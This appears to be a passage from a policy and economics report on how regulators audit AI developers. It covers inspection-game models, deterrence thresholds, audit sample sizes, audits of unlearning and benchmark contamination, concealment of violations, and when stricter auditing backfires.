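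Tsebelis defended the paradox against critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), using two new models. One lets each side be uncertain about the other, and the second gives both sides more than two options. Both models led to the same conclusion, though he acknowledged that rival models did not. One critic, Bianco, had argued that the two sides might reach a deal. Such a deal seems plausible in AI regulation, where the same few companies face the same officials year after year.

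Governments publish fines but often disclose little about how frequently they audit. If developers believed the regulator still audited half the time after the fine doubled, they would all comply until they noticed that audits had become rarer. That might take years in a young industry with few audits, so a larger fine could improve compliance for some time before less frequent auditing undid the gain.

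When an authority delegates auditing to a separate agency, more punishment can reduce deterrence. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees how many offenders its agency catches but not how hard the agency looks or how many offenders there are. In the earlier example of an industry with evenly spread gains, 80 of 100 developers violate the rule when the detection probability is 0.1, and the agency catches eight. At 0.4, only 20 violate, and the agency again catches eight. The authority cannot tell which has happened, so an agency that finds auditing burdensome will choose the lower level. The paper shows that raising the expected punishment can lower the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain, sometimes by enough to reduce deterrence overall. The result reverses if the agency's staff care strongly about preventing violations, in which case the authority can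 obtain only high levels of monitoring.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can control the payoffs in an inspection game and observe every choice, which nobody can do with AI developers. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced a laboratory design for testing the paradox. Rauhut and Junker then reported two experiments with 196 participants, who made 5,880 decisions in all.

The participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors, roles they kept for 30 rounds. In each round it formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of them and could pay 5 points to inspect. An inspection always revealed a theft if there was one, and the inspector then earned a reward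 of 10 points. A thief who was caught lost 6 points under low punishment and 25 under high punishment. Participants in one experiment played 15 rounds with low punishment and then 15 with high punishment, and those in the other played in the reverse order.

At the mixed equilibrium, people would steal half the time whatever the punishment, and the inspection rate would fall from 83% under low punishment to 20% under high. The table compares these predictions with the results, shown as the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

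| | Equilibrium | Punishment raised | Punishment lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when punishment was higher, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft fell by about 20 percentage points, when in theory it should not have fallen. Participants also often failed to maximize their expected points. Under high punishment in the first experiment, they stole about 40% of the time, even though a thief faced roughly a one-in-three chance of losing 25 points to gain 5.

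Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people's strategic reasoning is limited. They simulated players who decided partly from experience and partly at random, and found that a roughly equal mix matched the results well. They acknowledge that the simulation's outcome depends heavily on the kind of randomness they chose, so it is better evidence that limited reasoning could explain the pattern than that it does.

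For AI regulation, the experiments suggest that higher sanctions would probably improve compliance somewhat, and that regulators would offset part of the improvement by auditing less. The size of the effect could be quite different from that in the laboratory, where inspectors never missed a theft when they looked and learned after each round what their potential thief had done. A regulator that does not audit a developer usually learns nothing, so it may respond to changes in compliance late or not at all. Companies also make these decisions with lawyers and months of preparation, so they might behave more like the calculating players in the theory.

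### When the regulator can commit to an audit rate

A regulator can announce its audit rate in advance and keep to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call inspector leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). It can do this without announcing the audit dates. A developer that knew the dates could comply only for the audit, which matters, for example, when auditors check whether it has deleted data.

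Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that when the regulator announces the same audit rate as in the mixed equilibrium, the developer complies every time. He credits this result to earlier work by Maschler. At an accuracy of 0.5, a regulator without commitment audits half the time, and developers violate the rule 20% of the time. If the regulator announces a rate of 51%, a violator expects to lose $10.2 million to gain $10 million, so every developer complies, and one extra audit per 100 developers prevents all 20 violations. Von Stengel shows that developers comply even at exactly 50%, because otherwise the regulator could secure compliance by raising the rate slightly.

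The promise is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, audits find nothing, and a regulator free to change its mind will want to spend the money elsewhere. Developers that expect this will not believe the announcement, which leads back to the mixed equilibrium. Von Stengel therefore imagines using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. A law that fixed the audit rate, together with a budget that the agency could spend only on audits, might serve the same purpose.

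The regulator also needs a reason to commit, and one that cares only about its own findings has none. At an accuracy of 0.5 and without commitment, it spends $100 million auditing 50 of 100 developers and finds five violations worth $100 million to it, so it breaks even. If it commits, it spends about the same and finds nothing. Commitment makes sense only if the regulator counts the harm violations do. Suppose each violation does $30 million of harm, and finding it recovers $20 million of that. Without commitment, the 20 violations leave society $600 million worse off after recoveries and audit costs. Commitment reduces that loss to the cost of the audits, about $102 million. With the other figures unchanged, commitment is worthwhile whenever a violation does more than $5 million of harm.

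Committing to an audit rate makes the greatest difference when accurate audits cost more than their findings alone are worth. In the earlier case, where an audit cost $8 million and had an accuracy of 0.3, the regulator audited nobody and every developer violated the rule. Announcing an audit rate of just over 83% would make them all comply. This would cost almost $7 million per developer, so the regulator should commit to it only if a violation does more harm than that.

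A larger sanction helps again when the regulator commits to an audit rate in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that announces how often it will check claims for benefits. In its example, some applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and others to 2, and an applicant caught making a false claim for 2 loses 4. Applicants entitled to 1 do better by lying until the agency audits a quarter of the larger claims. As the audit rate passes one quarter, every dishonest applicant becomes honest, and the agency's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875. At exactly one quarter, applicants do equally well either way. Das and colleagues assume they would lie and so advise auditing slightly more, which in practice differs little from von Stengel's answer.

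They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can never leave such an agency worse off, because it can reduce its audit rate in proportion to the rise in the penalty without changing anyone's behaviour. If the penalty for a shortened risk test doubles to $80 million, a regulator that can commit to an audit rate can cut its announced rate from just over 50% to just over 25% and still have full compliance. A regulator that cannot commit would make almost the same cut, and one developer in five would still violate the rules.

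With 100 identical developers and an accuracy of 0.5, a committed regulator needs a budget for slightly more than 50 audits to deter them all. If it can afford only 40 and gives every developer the same chance of being audited, the detection probability is 0.2 and every developer violates the rule. It would do better to announce an audit rate of just over 50% for 78 developers and not audit the other 22, though this would be hard to defend in public unless those 22 were plainly the least dangerous.

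The timing of audits also affects compliance. Von Stengel examines an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period, where the inspected party knows how many have been used. If the inspector commits to its strategy in advance, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain and violates at every opportunity once they run out. Suppose that a regulator has one perfectly accurate audit to use over four quarters, and that a developer can gain $10 million by violating the rule in any quarter and would lose $40 million if caught. Von Stengel's formula gives the audit a one-in-seven chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a four-in-seven chance of falling in the last. Even this best possible schedule leaves an average of 0.86 violations a year, because after an early audit the developer can violate the rule in the remaining quarters without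 being caught.

The regulator could instead draw lots every quarter, with just over a 25% chance of an audit each time regardless of what had happened before. It would still carry out about one audit a year on average, but the developer could never rule out an audit, so it would always comply. The regulator would need a budget flexible enough to pay for two or three audits in some years. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency of this kind, with a public lottery deciding when to inspect.

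Commitment can also work when audits sometimes produce false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that if the inspector announces its procedures, the inspected party will comply under reasonable assumptions. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a book on verification, adds that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This fits the theory of commitment better than an equilibrium in which some violations always remain, although countries under treaty inspection may have many other reasons to comply.

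If audit accuracy is below the deterrence threshold, developers will not comply even if the regulator firmly promises to audit every one of them in every period. The regulator then has to raise the sanction or get better at recognising violations.

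## Why small departures from a required practice are hard to prove

An auditor's ability to recognise a violation depends partly on its size. The developer in the earlier examples either ran the full three-week risk test or cut it to four days. It could instead run the test for three weeks but leave out some of the slower questions. An auditor who can spot a four-day test may be unable to prove that anything is missing from this one, and the developer can take that into account when deciding how much to leave out.

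### Choosing the size of a violation

Economists who study pollution have long treated violations as a matter of degree, because a factory can exceed its limit by a little or a lot. *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* finds that a firm's response to a tighter standard depends on how fast the expected penalty grows with the size of the violation. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, considers a fine that rises in proportion to the excess pollution.

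Suppose a developer saves $10 million by leaving out most of the risk test and $1 million by leaving out a small part. If the sanction is $40 million in both cases, a detection probability of 0.025 is enough to deter the small omission. But few regulators would punish the two equally. If the sanction for the small omission is $4 million, in proportion to the gain, deterring either omission requires a detection probability of 0.25. The auditor then has to be as likely to prove the small omission as the large one, even though the small one leaves much less evidence.

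Evidence of a violation is weakest where compliant developers' records also vary. Suppose a rule requires staff to review at least half of the actions that a monitoring system flags as suspicious, and a developer's staff review 45%. An auditor who randomly samples 100 flagged actions might find that staff reviewed 46. A developer that reviews exactly half could easily produce the same result by chance.

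### How many checks find at least one failure

The arithmetic is simplest when a single failure is enough to establish a violation. If a share f of a developer's work fails to meet a requirement, a randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − f, and m independent checks all pass with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) use this calculation in their proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. AI now writes most of the new code at the leading developers, and the three researchers worry that staff approve work they do not understand. Under their proposal, an independent auditor would select a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. The auditor would give a pass, a conditional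 pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer could not release any system that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

They calculate how many audits the auditor needs to find at least one failure.

| Share of work that fails | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
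| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits per quarter would almost certainly expose a developer whose staff did not understand 25% of their work. If staff did not understand 5% of their work, the same 17 audits would find nothing about 42% of the time. If the figure were 1%, it would take 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a failure.

The table's figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every failure it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the 17 audits would rise to 35 and the 90 to 182. The auditor must also select work at random, and the failures must be independent of each other. An auditor who took all 17 pieces of work from one team would learn little about the rest of the company.

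When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors use warning signs, such as a drop in the time people spend reviewing code, to decide what to audit. This should find failures sooner, but auditors can't use the results to estimate how common failures are, so some audits would still be chosen at random. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI developer, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature.

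When a developer carries out a practice only a few times, the auditor may have to check nearly every instance. If a team completes 40 pieces of work in a quarter and two of them fail, an auditor who checks 17 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one failure, and would have to check 36 to have a 99% chance. If a developer runs a risk test twelve times a year and shortens it once, the auditor has to examine all twelve runs to be sure of finding the shortened one.

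Finding one failure also reveals little about how many there are. One failure in 17 audits is statistically compatible with a failure rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 29%. Even if the rate were 16%, an auditor would find no failures in 17 audits about one time in 20. If a rule allows some failures, or if the sanction depends on how many there were, the auditor has to estimate the failure rate rather than just find a failure.

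### The smallest gap an auditor can prove

The margin of error sets a limit on that estimate. For a true rate near 50%, 95% of random samples of n records fall within about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n)

of it. The margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 records and 9.8 points with 100. To halve the margin, the auditor needs four times as many records, so proving a gap of one point takes roughly 10,000.

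In the flagged-actions example, an auditor with 1,000 records would find the developer's 45% significantly below the required 50% about 89% of the time, compared with only about 17% for an auditor with 100 records. Statisticians call this probability the power of a test, and it corresponds to the detection accuracy, d, for a violation of that size. With a deterrence threshold of 0.25, 100-record audits would not deter this developer even if they happened every period, because 0.17 is below the threshold.

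*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to a regulator every six months for six years. In one version, the company overstates the figure by five points. The first audit exposes the overstatement if the report rests on 1,000 records. With only 100 records, the gap is within the margin of error, and the auditor never proves it under any ordinary audit schedule. One simulated auditor responds to a suspicious gap by auditing every later report, and it finds the same gap each time but cannot prove a violation. The simulation compares each report with its own margin of error, so a real auditor that could combine evidence from several periods would do better.

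Studies of AI models run into the same limit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, examine audits of whether a developer trained a model on questions from a public test, which would inflate its score. They point out that an audit can report "no evidence" either because the model never saw the questions or because the audit was too weak to tell. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the smallest share of leaked questions that an auditor can detect is roughly

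2.486/(e × √m),

where m is the number of questions checked and e measures how differently the model behaves on questions it has seen. If e is 1, an auditor needs about 100 questions to detect a leak of one quarter of the test, and about 2,500 to detect a leak of one twentieth. A less revealing check, with e at 0.5, doubles the smallest detectable share. Shihab and colleagues found that this formula was unreliable for planning small audits, failing in all nine of the cases where their data were otherwise suitable, so they recommend simulating the actual test beforehand.

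Moderate effects are also hard to confirm with other audit methods. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors. With small samples, the method rarely confirms a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. An auditor also doesn't know the size of a departure in advance, so it can't calculate how many records it will need. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of privacy guarantees by letting the auditor choose the sample size as evidence comes in.

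### A game about deleted data

These calculations take the size of the departure as given. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead models a developer who chooses the size and an auditor who responds. The paper is about machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. European and Chinese law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a file does not remove what a model learned from it. Retraining the model without the data would remove it, but this is too expensive for large models, so developers use cheaper methods that leave some trace of the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a process in which a data owner asks for deletion, the developer returns a model supposedly free of the data's influence, and an auditor checks whether it is.

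The developer chooses ε, which measures how much trace of the deleted data it leaves. The likelihood of obtaining any particular kind of model can differ between unlearning the data and never having used it by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0, the two procedures are practically indistinguishable, and an infinite ε means that the developer ignored the deletion request. More thorough removal makes the AI model less accurate. This loss of accuracy is modeled as Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people want deleted and G depends on the AI model.

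The auditor runs m tests without telling the developer how many. Each test misses the trace with probability e^(−ε) if false alarms are negligible, and a single failed test counts as a violation. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − e^(−mε).

This is the earlier sampling formula with a failure rate of 1 − e^(−ε), where ε is the trace. One test has about a 10% chance of finding a failure when the trace is 0.1, and about a 63% chance when it is 1.

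Each test costs the auditor c, and detection brings in a fine F. Lin and colleagues also let the auditor care about how thoroughly the developer removes data. However, a developer that cannot see the number of tests will not respond to it, so the auditor simply maximises fines minus costs. The best number of tests is zero if ε is below c/F, and otherwise

m = ln(Fε/c)/ε.

The table applies this formula with a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test. Fractions are averages.

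| Trace left (ε) | Best number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

For a trace of 0.04, the first test costs 1 and brings in an average fine of about 0.8, so testing is not worthwhile. With a somewhat larger trace, a test brings in more than it costs on average but still usually misses the violation, so the auditor runs several. The number of tests peaks at ε = 2.718 × c/F, or about 0.14. Above that, the auditor needs fewer tests because each is more likely to find the violation, and the overall chance of detection keeps rising. Audits also rose and then fell as accuracy improved in the inspection game, but accuracy there was fixed, whereas here the developer decides how easy its violation is to detect.

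More tests lead the developer to remove the data more thoroughly, but each additional test has less effect than the one before, because removing the last traces reduces accuracy the most. Larger fines have diminishing returns for the same reason. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the auditor always runs some tests and the developer always leaves some trace of the data.

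### Why more deletion requests can mean fewer tests

When people ask for more data to be deleted, removing it thoroughly damages the AI model more, so the developer leaves a larger trace of it. The auditor first responds with more tests, but can run fewer once the trace passes the peak in the table. Lin and colleagues call this the unlearning audit paradox and show that it occurs only when both fines and the number of requests are high. If fines are low, the number of tests keeps rising as requests increase.

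The effect may be small. With G at 2,000, as in the paper's simulations, and the same fine and cost as before, its equations give the following results.

| Share of data deleted | Trace left (ε) | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.060 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.177 | 7.1 | 72% |

The number of tests more than doubles between the first and third rows, then falls by only about 3%. With a fine of 30 it falls further, but never by more than about 12%. A regulator with these figures would have little reason to plan for fewer tests. The early rows matter more, because detection is weakest where the developer departs least from full removal.

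In pollution economics, Stranlund (2010) similarly shows that a regulator can sometimes spend less on monitoring by letting firms evade part of an emissions tax. One condition for this is that larger violations are more likely to lead to a sanction, which also drives the paradox here.

Lin and colleagues compare their prediction with practice in Europe and China. They describe Europe as having mild fines and relatively few deletion requests, and note that several countries there, including the Netherlands and Sweden, have increased audits. China has steeper fines, and its 2025 rules call for less frequent audits of how companies handle personal information. They claim only that this pattern is consistent with their model. The evidence is weak because the two jurisdictions differ in many other ways, and because they expect a high volume of requests in China but do not report a figure.

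### Announced and unannounced tests

In a second version of the game, the auditor announces the number of tests before the developer decides how much data to remove. The auditor always does better this way because it can announce the number it would have run in secret and get the same result, or choose a number that works better. Commitment gives the auditor the same advantage in the inspection game, where it produced full compliance, but in this game it may weaken compliance.

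An auditor that cares enough about net revenue (fines minus costs) announces fewer tests, and the developer leaves a larger trace of the data, but one that cares mostly about deletion announces more tests and gets more thorough removal. The simulations give the two goals equal weight, but the fine is 20 and the trace is usually around 0.1, so revenue has much more influence on the auditor's choice. With 2% of the data deleted, announcing the number of tests reduces that number from 6.2 to about 2.7 and raises the trace from 0.084 to about 0.118. The auditor's net revenue rises from 1.9 to about 2.8, while the chance of detection falls from 40% to 27%. Lin and colleagues describe announcement as a win for both sides, and the auditor and the developer do both benefit, but the people who asked for deletion get less of their data removed.

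### What the experiments test

Lin and colleagues trained a simple model with 7,850 parameters to recognise handwritten digits on 1,000 images and evaluated it on 400. They removed data to different degrees and measured how much accuracy fell. As predicted, the loss of accuracy rose steeply as removal became more thorough. This supports one assumption of the game for one small model.

The results for detection and for the auditor's and developer's choices come from equations, not from audits of these models or observations of how companies respond. Announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over a method that ignores the developer's response, and by up to 563% over unannounced auditing. Even a small gain can produce a large percentage when the starting payoff is close to zero. With 1% of the data deleted, for instance, the unannounced auditor's fines exceed its costs by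 only about 0.3.

Small traces would be even harder to find than the tables suggest, because the detection formula rests on two optimistic assumptions. It assumes the most powerful test theoretically possible, but Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) write in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that no existing method of checking is both accurate and broadly applicable. It also assumes that the tests are independent, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may produce the same errors.

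### Whether a strict pass mark would help

Treating any shortfall as a violation avoids these difficulties where an auditor can establish the facts exactly. If a rule requires a test to run for 21 days and a reliable log shows 19, the auditor can prove the violation even though it is small. An auditor can also check whether a record was deleted from an ordinary database by searching for it. Rules about things that auditors can count make small departures easier to prove, but they risk encouraging box-ticking.

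Strictness works badly when the evidence is statistical. Suppose each check of a compliant developer has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. Then 90 independent checks would falsely flag 99% of compliant developers at least once. Their results would look the same as those of a developer that violated the practice 5% of the time and was audited with a perfect check.

The game about deleted data has the same weakness, because a developer is fined if it fails even one test. The main analysis leaves out false alarms, but the full detection formula includes them. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, which Lin and colleagues describe as a common upper limit, a developer that removed every trace of the data would have a 30% chance of failing at least one of seven tests. This weakens the incentive to comply.

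In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, an honest company whose reports varied only by chance had about a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged in each audit. Over four audits, the risk was between 16.5% and 19.5%, depending on the schedule. A standard correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more audits, reduced it to 6.5% or less. The correction also slowed the detection of a company that calculated its figure in several ways and reported the most flattering result. Under regular audits, the average delay was 1.5 reporting periods, or nine months.

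A stricter standard of proof can leave an audit almost unable to detect violations. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether a model does suspiciously well on the public version of a set of questions. It uses a strict rule to avoid false accusations, and describes that rule as a weak detector. With fewer than 200 questions, the audit could not detect any advantage on the public version.

A regulator could instead set a tolerance and punish only departures beyond it. This protects honest developers, but the others then know how far they can depart without being punished. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a five-point tolerance allowed a five-point overstatement no matter how many records the report was based on. They also tested a rule requiring at least 500 records per report, which lowers the margin of error to about 4.4 points, so a five-point gap can be proved. The rule also stops companies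 from using small samples to hide overstatements, but it flags honest companies that have fewer than 500 records.

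## When more auditing lowers compliance and when moderate auditing works best

In most of the examples so far, making violations easier to detect either improved compliance or left it unchanged. But stronger auditing can also lower compliance. Sometimes weak auditing is worse than none, and auditing helps only once it is strong. In other cases, auditing helps up to a point, and making it stricter undoes some of the good. A regulator with a small budget needs to know which case it faces. If weak auditing backfires, the regulator may do better not to audit a practice at all. If moderate auditing works best, a small budget may be close to ideal.

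Both patterns describe how developers respond to audits. The number of audits a regulator finds worthwhile can also rise and then fall, as in the inspection game and in Lin and colleagues' game about deleted data. This happens because of the regulator's costs and doesn't mean that audits make developers behave worse.

### Hiding violations

A developer that shortens a risk test can spend money to make the violation harder to find. For example, engineers could invent plausible log entries for the missing days, or managers could avoid putting the decision in writing. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, analysed offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of detection.

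Suppose, as before, that the developer gains $10 million from the violation and loses $40 million if the regulator finds it. The developer can pay $4 million to hide the violation, which halves the chance that the regulator finds it. These figures are illustrative. P is the chance that the regulator finds an unhidden violation. On average, the developer's options are worth the following, in millions of dollars:

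| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Comply | 0 |
| Violate openly | 10 − 40P |
| Violate and hide it | 10 − 4 − 20P = 6 − 20P |

The developer does best by violating openly when P is below 0.2 and by hiding its violations when P is between 0.2 and 0.3. It complies only when P is above 0.3, but would comply above 0.25 if it could not hide anything. The next table shows the average results for 100 such developers.

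| P | What developers do | Violations found | Violations not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Violate openly | 10 | 90 |
| 0.19 | Violate openly | 19 | 81 |
| 0.21 | Violate and hide it | 10.5 | 89.5 |
| 0.29 | Violate and hide it | 14.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.31 | Comply | 0 | 0 |

Compliance doesn't fall at any point, because every developer violates the rule until P reaches 0.3. However, a regulator that strengthens its audits from P = 0.19 to P = 0.21 finds about half as many violations, so it can order fewer developers to run the missing tests. Each developer also wastes $4 million on hiding. The regulator might mistake the drop in findings for better compliance and stop strengthening its audits before P reaches 0.3.

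The damage is smaller when developers' gains differ. If gains are spread evenly from zero to $20 million, compliance keeps rising with P, but only half as fast once developers start to hide violations. At P = 0.4, 60 developers in 100 comply, compared with 80 if none hid violations. The regulator misses only slightly more violations as P goes from 0.19 to 0.21, about 53 instead of 50.

Hiding causes this problem only if it is cheap and effective enough. If hiding costs h and leaves a share k of the original chance of detection, it is the developer's best option at some level of auditing only when

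h < g × (1 − k).

In the example, this means hiding must cost less than $5 million. A regulator could therefore remove the problem by making hiding more expensive, for instance by requiring test logs to be saved automatically where the developer cannot edit them. Raising the cost of hiding from $4 million to $5 million brings the threshold back down to 0.25 with no more audits. Punishing concealment separately would also work. The developer would never hide if a hidden violation carried a sanction of at least $48 million and an open one still carried $40 million.

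If hiding is very effective, more audits of the same kind may be useless. Suppose the same $4 million reduced the chance of discovery to a tenth of its original level. The developer would then comply only if P exceeded 1.5, which is impossible, so it would hide the violation even if the regulator were certain to find open ones.

Larger fines can also lead to hiding. If P is 0.15 and the sanction is $40 million, the developer violates openly. At $60 million, it hides the violation, which lowers the chance of discovery to 0.075. At $80 million, hiding is no longer profitable, so the developer complies. Malik concludes that because hiding is costly, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, which weakens Becker's case for combining huge fines with little detection.

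### Treating a fine as a price

Some developers follow safety rules because they think they should, and weak auditing could undermine that motive. The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of Israeli day-care centres. When some of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

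Suppose a developer's managers would give up $12 million to avoid breaking a safety rule. Breaking it would gain them only $10 million, so they comply without any audits. Then the regulator introduces audits and a $40 million sanction. The managers begin to treat the sanction as an ordinary business cost, and the amount they would give up to avoid breaking the rule falls to $2 million. The expected sanction has to cover the remaining $8 million, so they comply only if the detection probability is at least 0.2. In this example, weak audits cause all such developers to stop complying, and strong audits bring them all back into compliance.

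Weak audits can backfire in this way only if developers would have complied without them. If the managers' reluctance had been worth only $4 million, they would already have been breaking the rule, so weak audits could not have made them start. Managers must also be able to see the sanction as a price for breaking the rule. A fixed fine is easy to see this way, but an order to withdraw a model or a public finding that the company broke the law probably isn't.

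The day-care study is only indirect evidence about auditing. The teachers always knew which parents were late, so the centres changed the penalty but not the chance of detection. The fine was also small and almost certain, whereas a fine for an AI violation may be large and unlikely, and companies may not respond as parents do. Field studies of tax audits bear more directly on whether weak inspections reduce compliance. Still, lateness persisted after the fine ended, which suggests that a regulator that damages goodwill with weak audits may not be able to restore it by stopping them.

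### Neglecting work that nobody audits

An auditor can check whether a developer ran a list of tests and kept the records, but will find it much harder to check whether engineers looked into strange behaviour that was not on the list. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in a general model where people have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so weaker rewards may produce better results overall.

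Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer has ten units of safety staff, and that safety equals the square root of the product of audited and unaudited work, so neither kind of work produces any safety without the other.

| Auditing | Staff on audited work | Staff on unaudited work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 3 |

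Moderate auditing improves safety because the developer had been neglecting its tests and records. Under strict auditing, the developer moves too many people into that work and becomes less safe than it was under very weak auditing. Compliance with the audited practices rises throughout, so audit results are best under strict auditing, even though the developer is least safe then.

The result depends on the number of safety staff being fixed. If strict audits led the developer to hire four more people for unaudited work, there would be nine people on audited work and five on unaudited work, and safety would rise to about 6.7. Safety would also rise if the extra hours on audited work came from product development instead of unaudited work. The result also depends on the two kinds of work complementing each other. If either could replace the other, safety would be their sum, which is 10 in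 every row of the table. Finally, the developer must already be doing useful unaudited work by choice, since otherwise there is none for stricter audits to displace.

A regulator can limit the problem by making it harder to predict what it will audit. If the company with 20 data controls knows which eight an auditor will inspect, the audit gives it no reason to maintain the other 12. Choosing the eight at random gives the company some reason to maintain all 20. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend weighting the sample towards controls that are likely to be deficient. This should find more deficiencies per inspection, but a company that can guess which controls the auditor considers safe could neglect them, so some of the sample should remain random.

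Random selection does not help with work that an auditor cannot judge at all. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for weaker incentives applies best to such work, and early AI safety research may include a lot of it.

### Enforcing a practice that is wrong for some projects

Strict auditing can also enforce a mistake in the rule. Suppose a rule requires the same risk test for 100 AI projects. For 80 ordinary projects, the test costs $10 million per project and prevents an average of $15 million in harm. For the other 20, the test is badly suited to the model and takes much longer, so it costs $20 million and prevents only $5 million in harm. The sanction for skipping the test is $40 million for every project.

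The ordinary projects comply once the detection probability reaches 0.25, and the unusual ones once it reaches 0.5. The table shows the rule's total benefit in this illustration, before subtracting the cost of the audits.

| Detection probability | Ordinary projects | Unusual projects | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Violate | Violate | 0 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | Comply | Violate | 400 |
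| 0.5 or above | Comply | Comply | 100 |

Moderate auditing works best because it deters harmful violations but not the others. This depends on the developers with a good reason to skip the test also being the ones that gain the most by skipping it. In practice, the developers that gain the most may instead be those in the greatest hurry, and their models may be the most dangerous.

If the badly suited test is cheap, the pattern reverses. Suppose the test costs the 20 unusual projects only $5 million each but does $10 million of harm per project, because engineers rely on its results and skip a more suitable test. These projects comply once the detection probability reaches 0.125. Between 0.125 and 0.25, they are the only projects that comply, even though the rule is wrong for them, and the total loss is $300 million. Above 0.25, the ordinary projects also comply, and there is a total gain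 of $100 million. The same kind of error in a rule can therefore make weak auditing backfire or strict auditing excessive, depending on which projects gain the most from violating the rule.

In both versions, the regulator would do better to correct the rule than to adjust its audits. It could let a developer apply for an exemption before skipping the test, and the auditor could then check the reasons. If the regulator exempted only the 20 unusual projects, any detection probability of 0.25 or more would produce the full benefit of $400 million. But exemptions give developers another way to avoid a rule, and regulators may lack the expertise to judge them. This problem is most serious while safety practices are immature, which was also why Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles instead of specific rules.

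### A model in which stronger audits always help

Formal models that vary how strongly AI companies are audited seem to be rare. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents one and does not find that stronger audits backfire. In the model, an AI vendor sells a system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to do to reduce the risk of harm. To win the sale, it must reach a minimum level of auditability, for example by supplying documents and standard test results. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system.

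The vendor's expected penalty depends on the probability of harm and on how likely it is that someone will have usable evidence. Some of that evidence comes from the vendor's own documents and some from the customer's monitoring. Independent audits add to it without depending on either. The vendor reduces harm by an amount equal to

(penalty ÷ cost of reducing harm) × (exposure through its documents and its customer + exposure through independent audits),

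up to the point where no risk remains. Exposure here is an index of how strongly the available evidence threatens the vendor, and it can exceed 1.

The vendor never makes itself more auditable than required, because doing so would cost money and produce evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets this visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society. Proxy compliance is most likely when the customer cannot easily switch vendors. Such a customer can do little with evidence of a problem, so it monitors less, and the vendor has less to fear.

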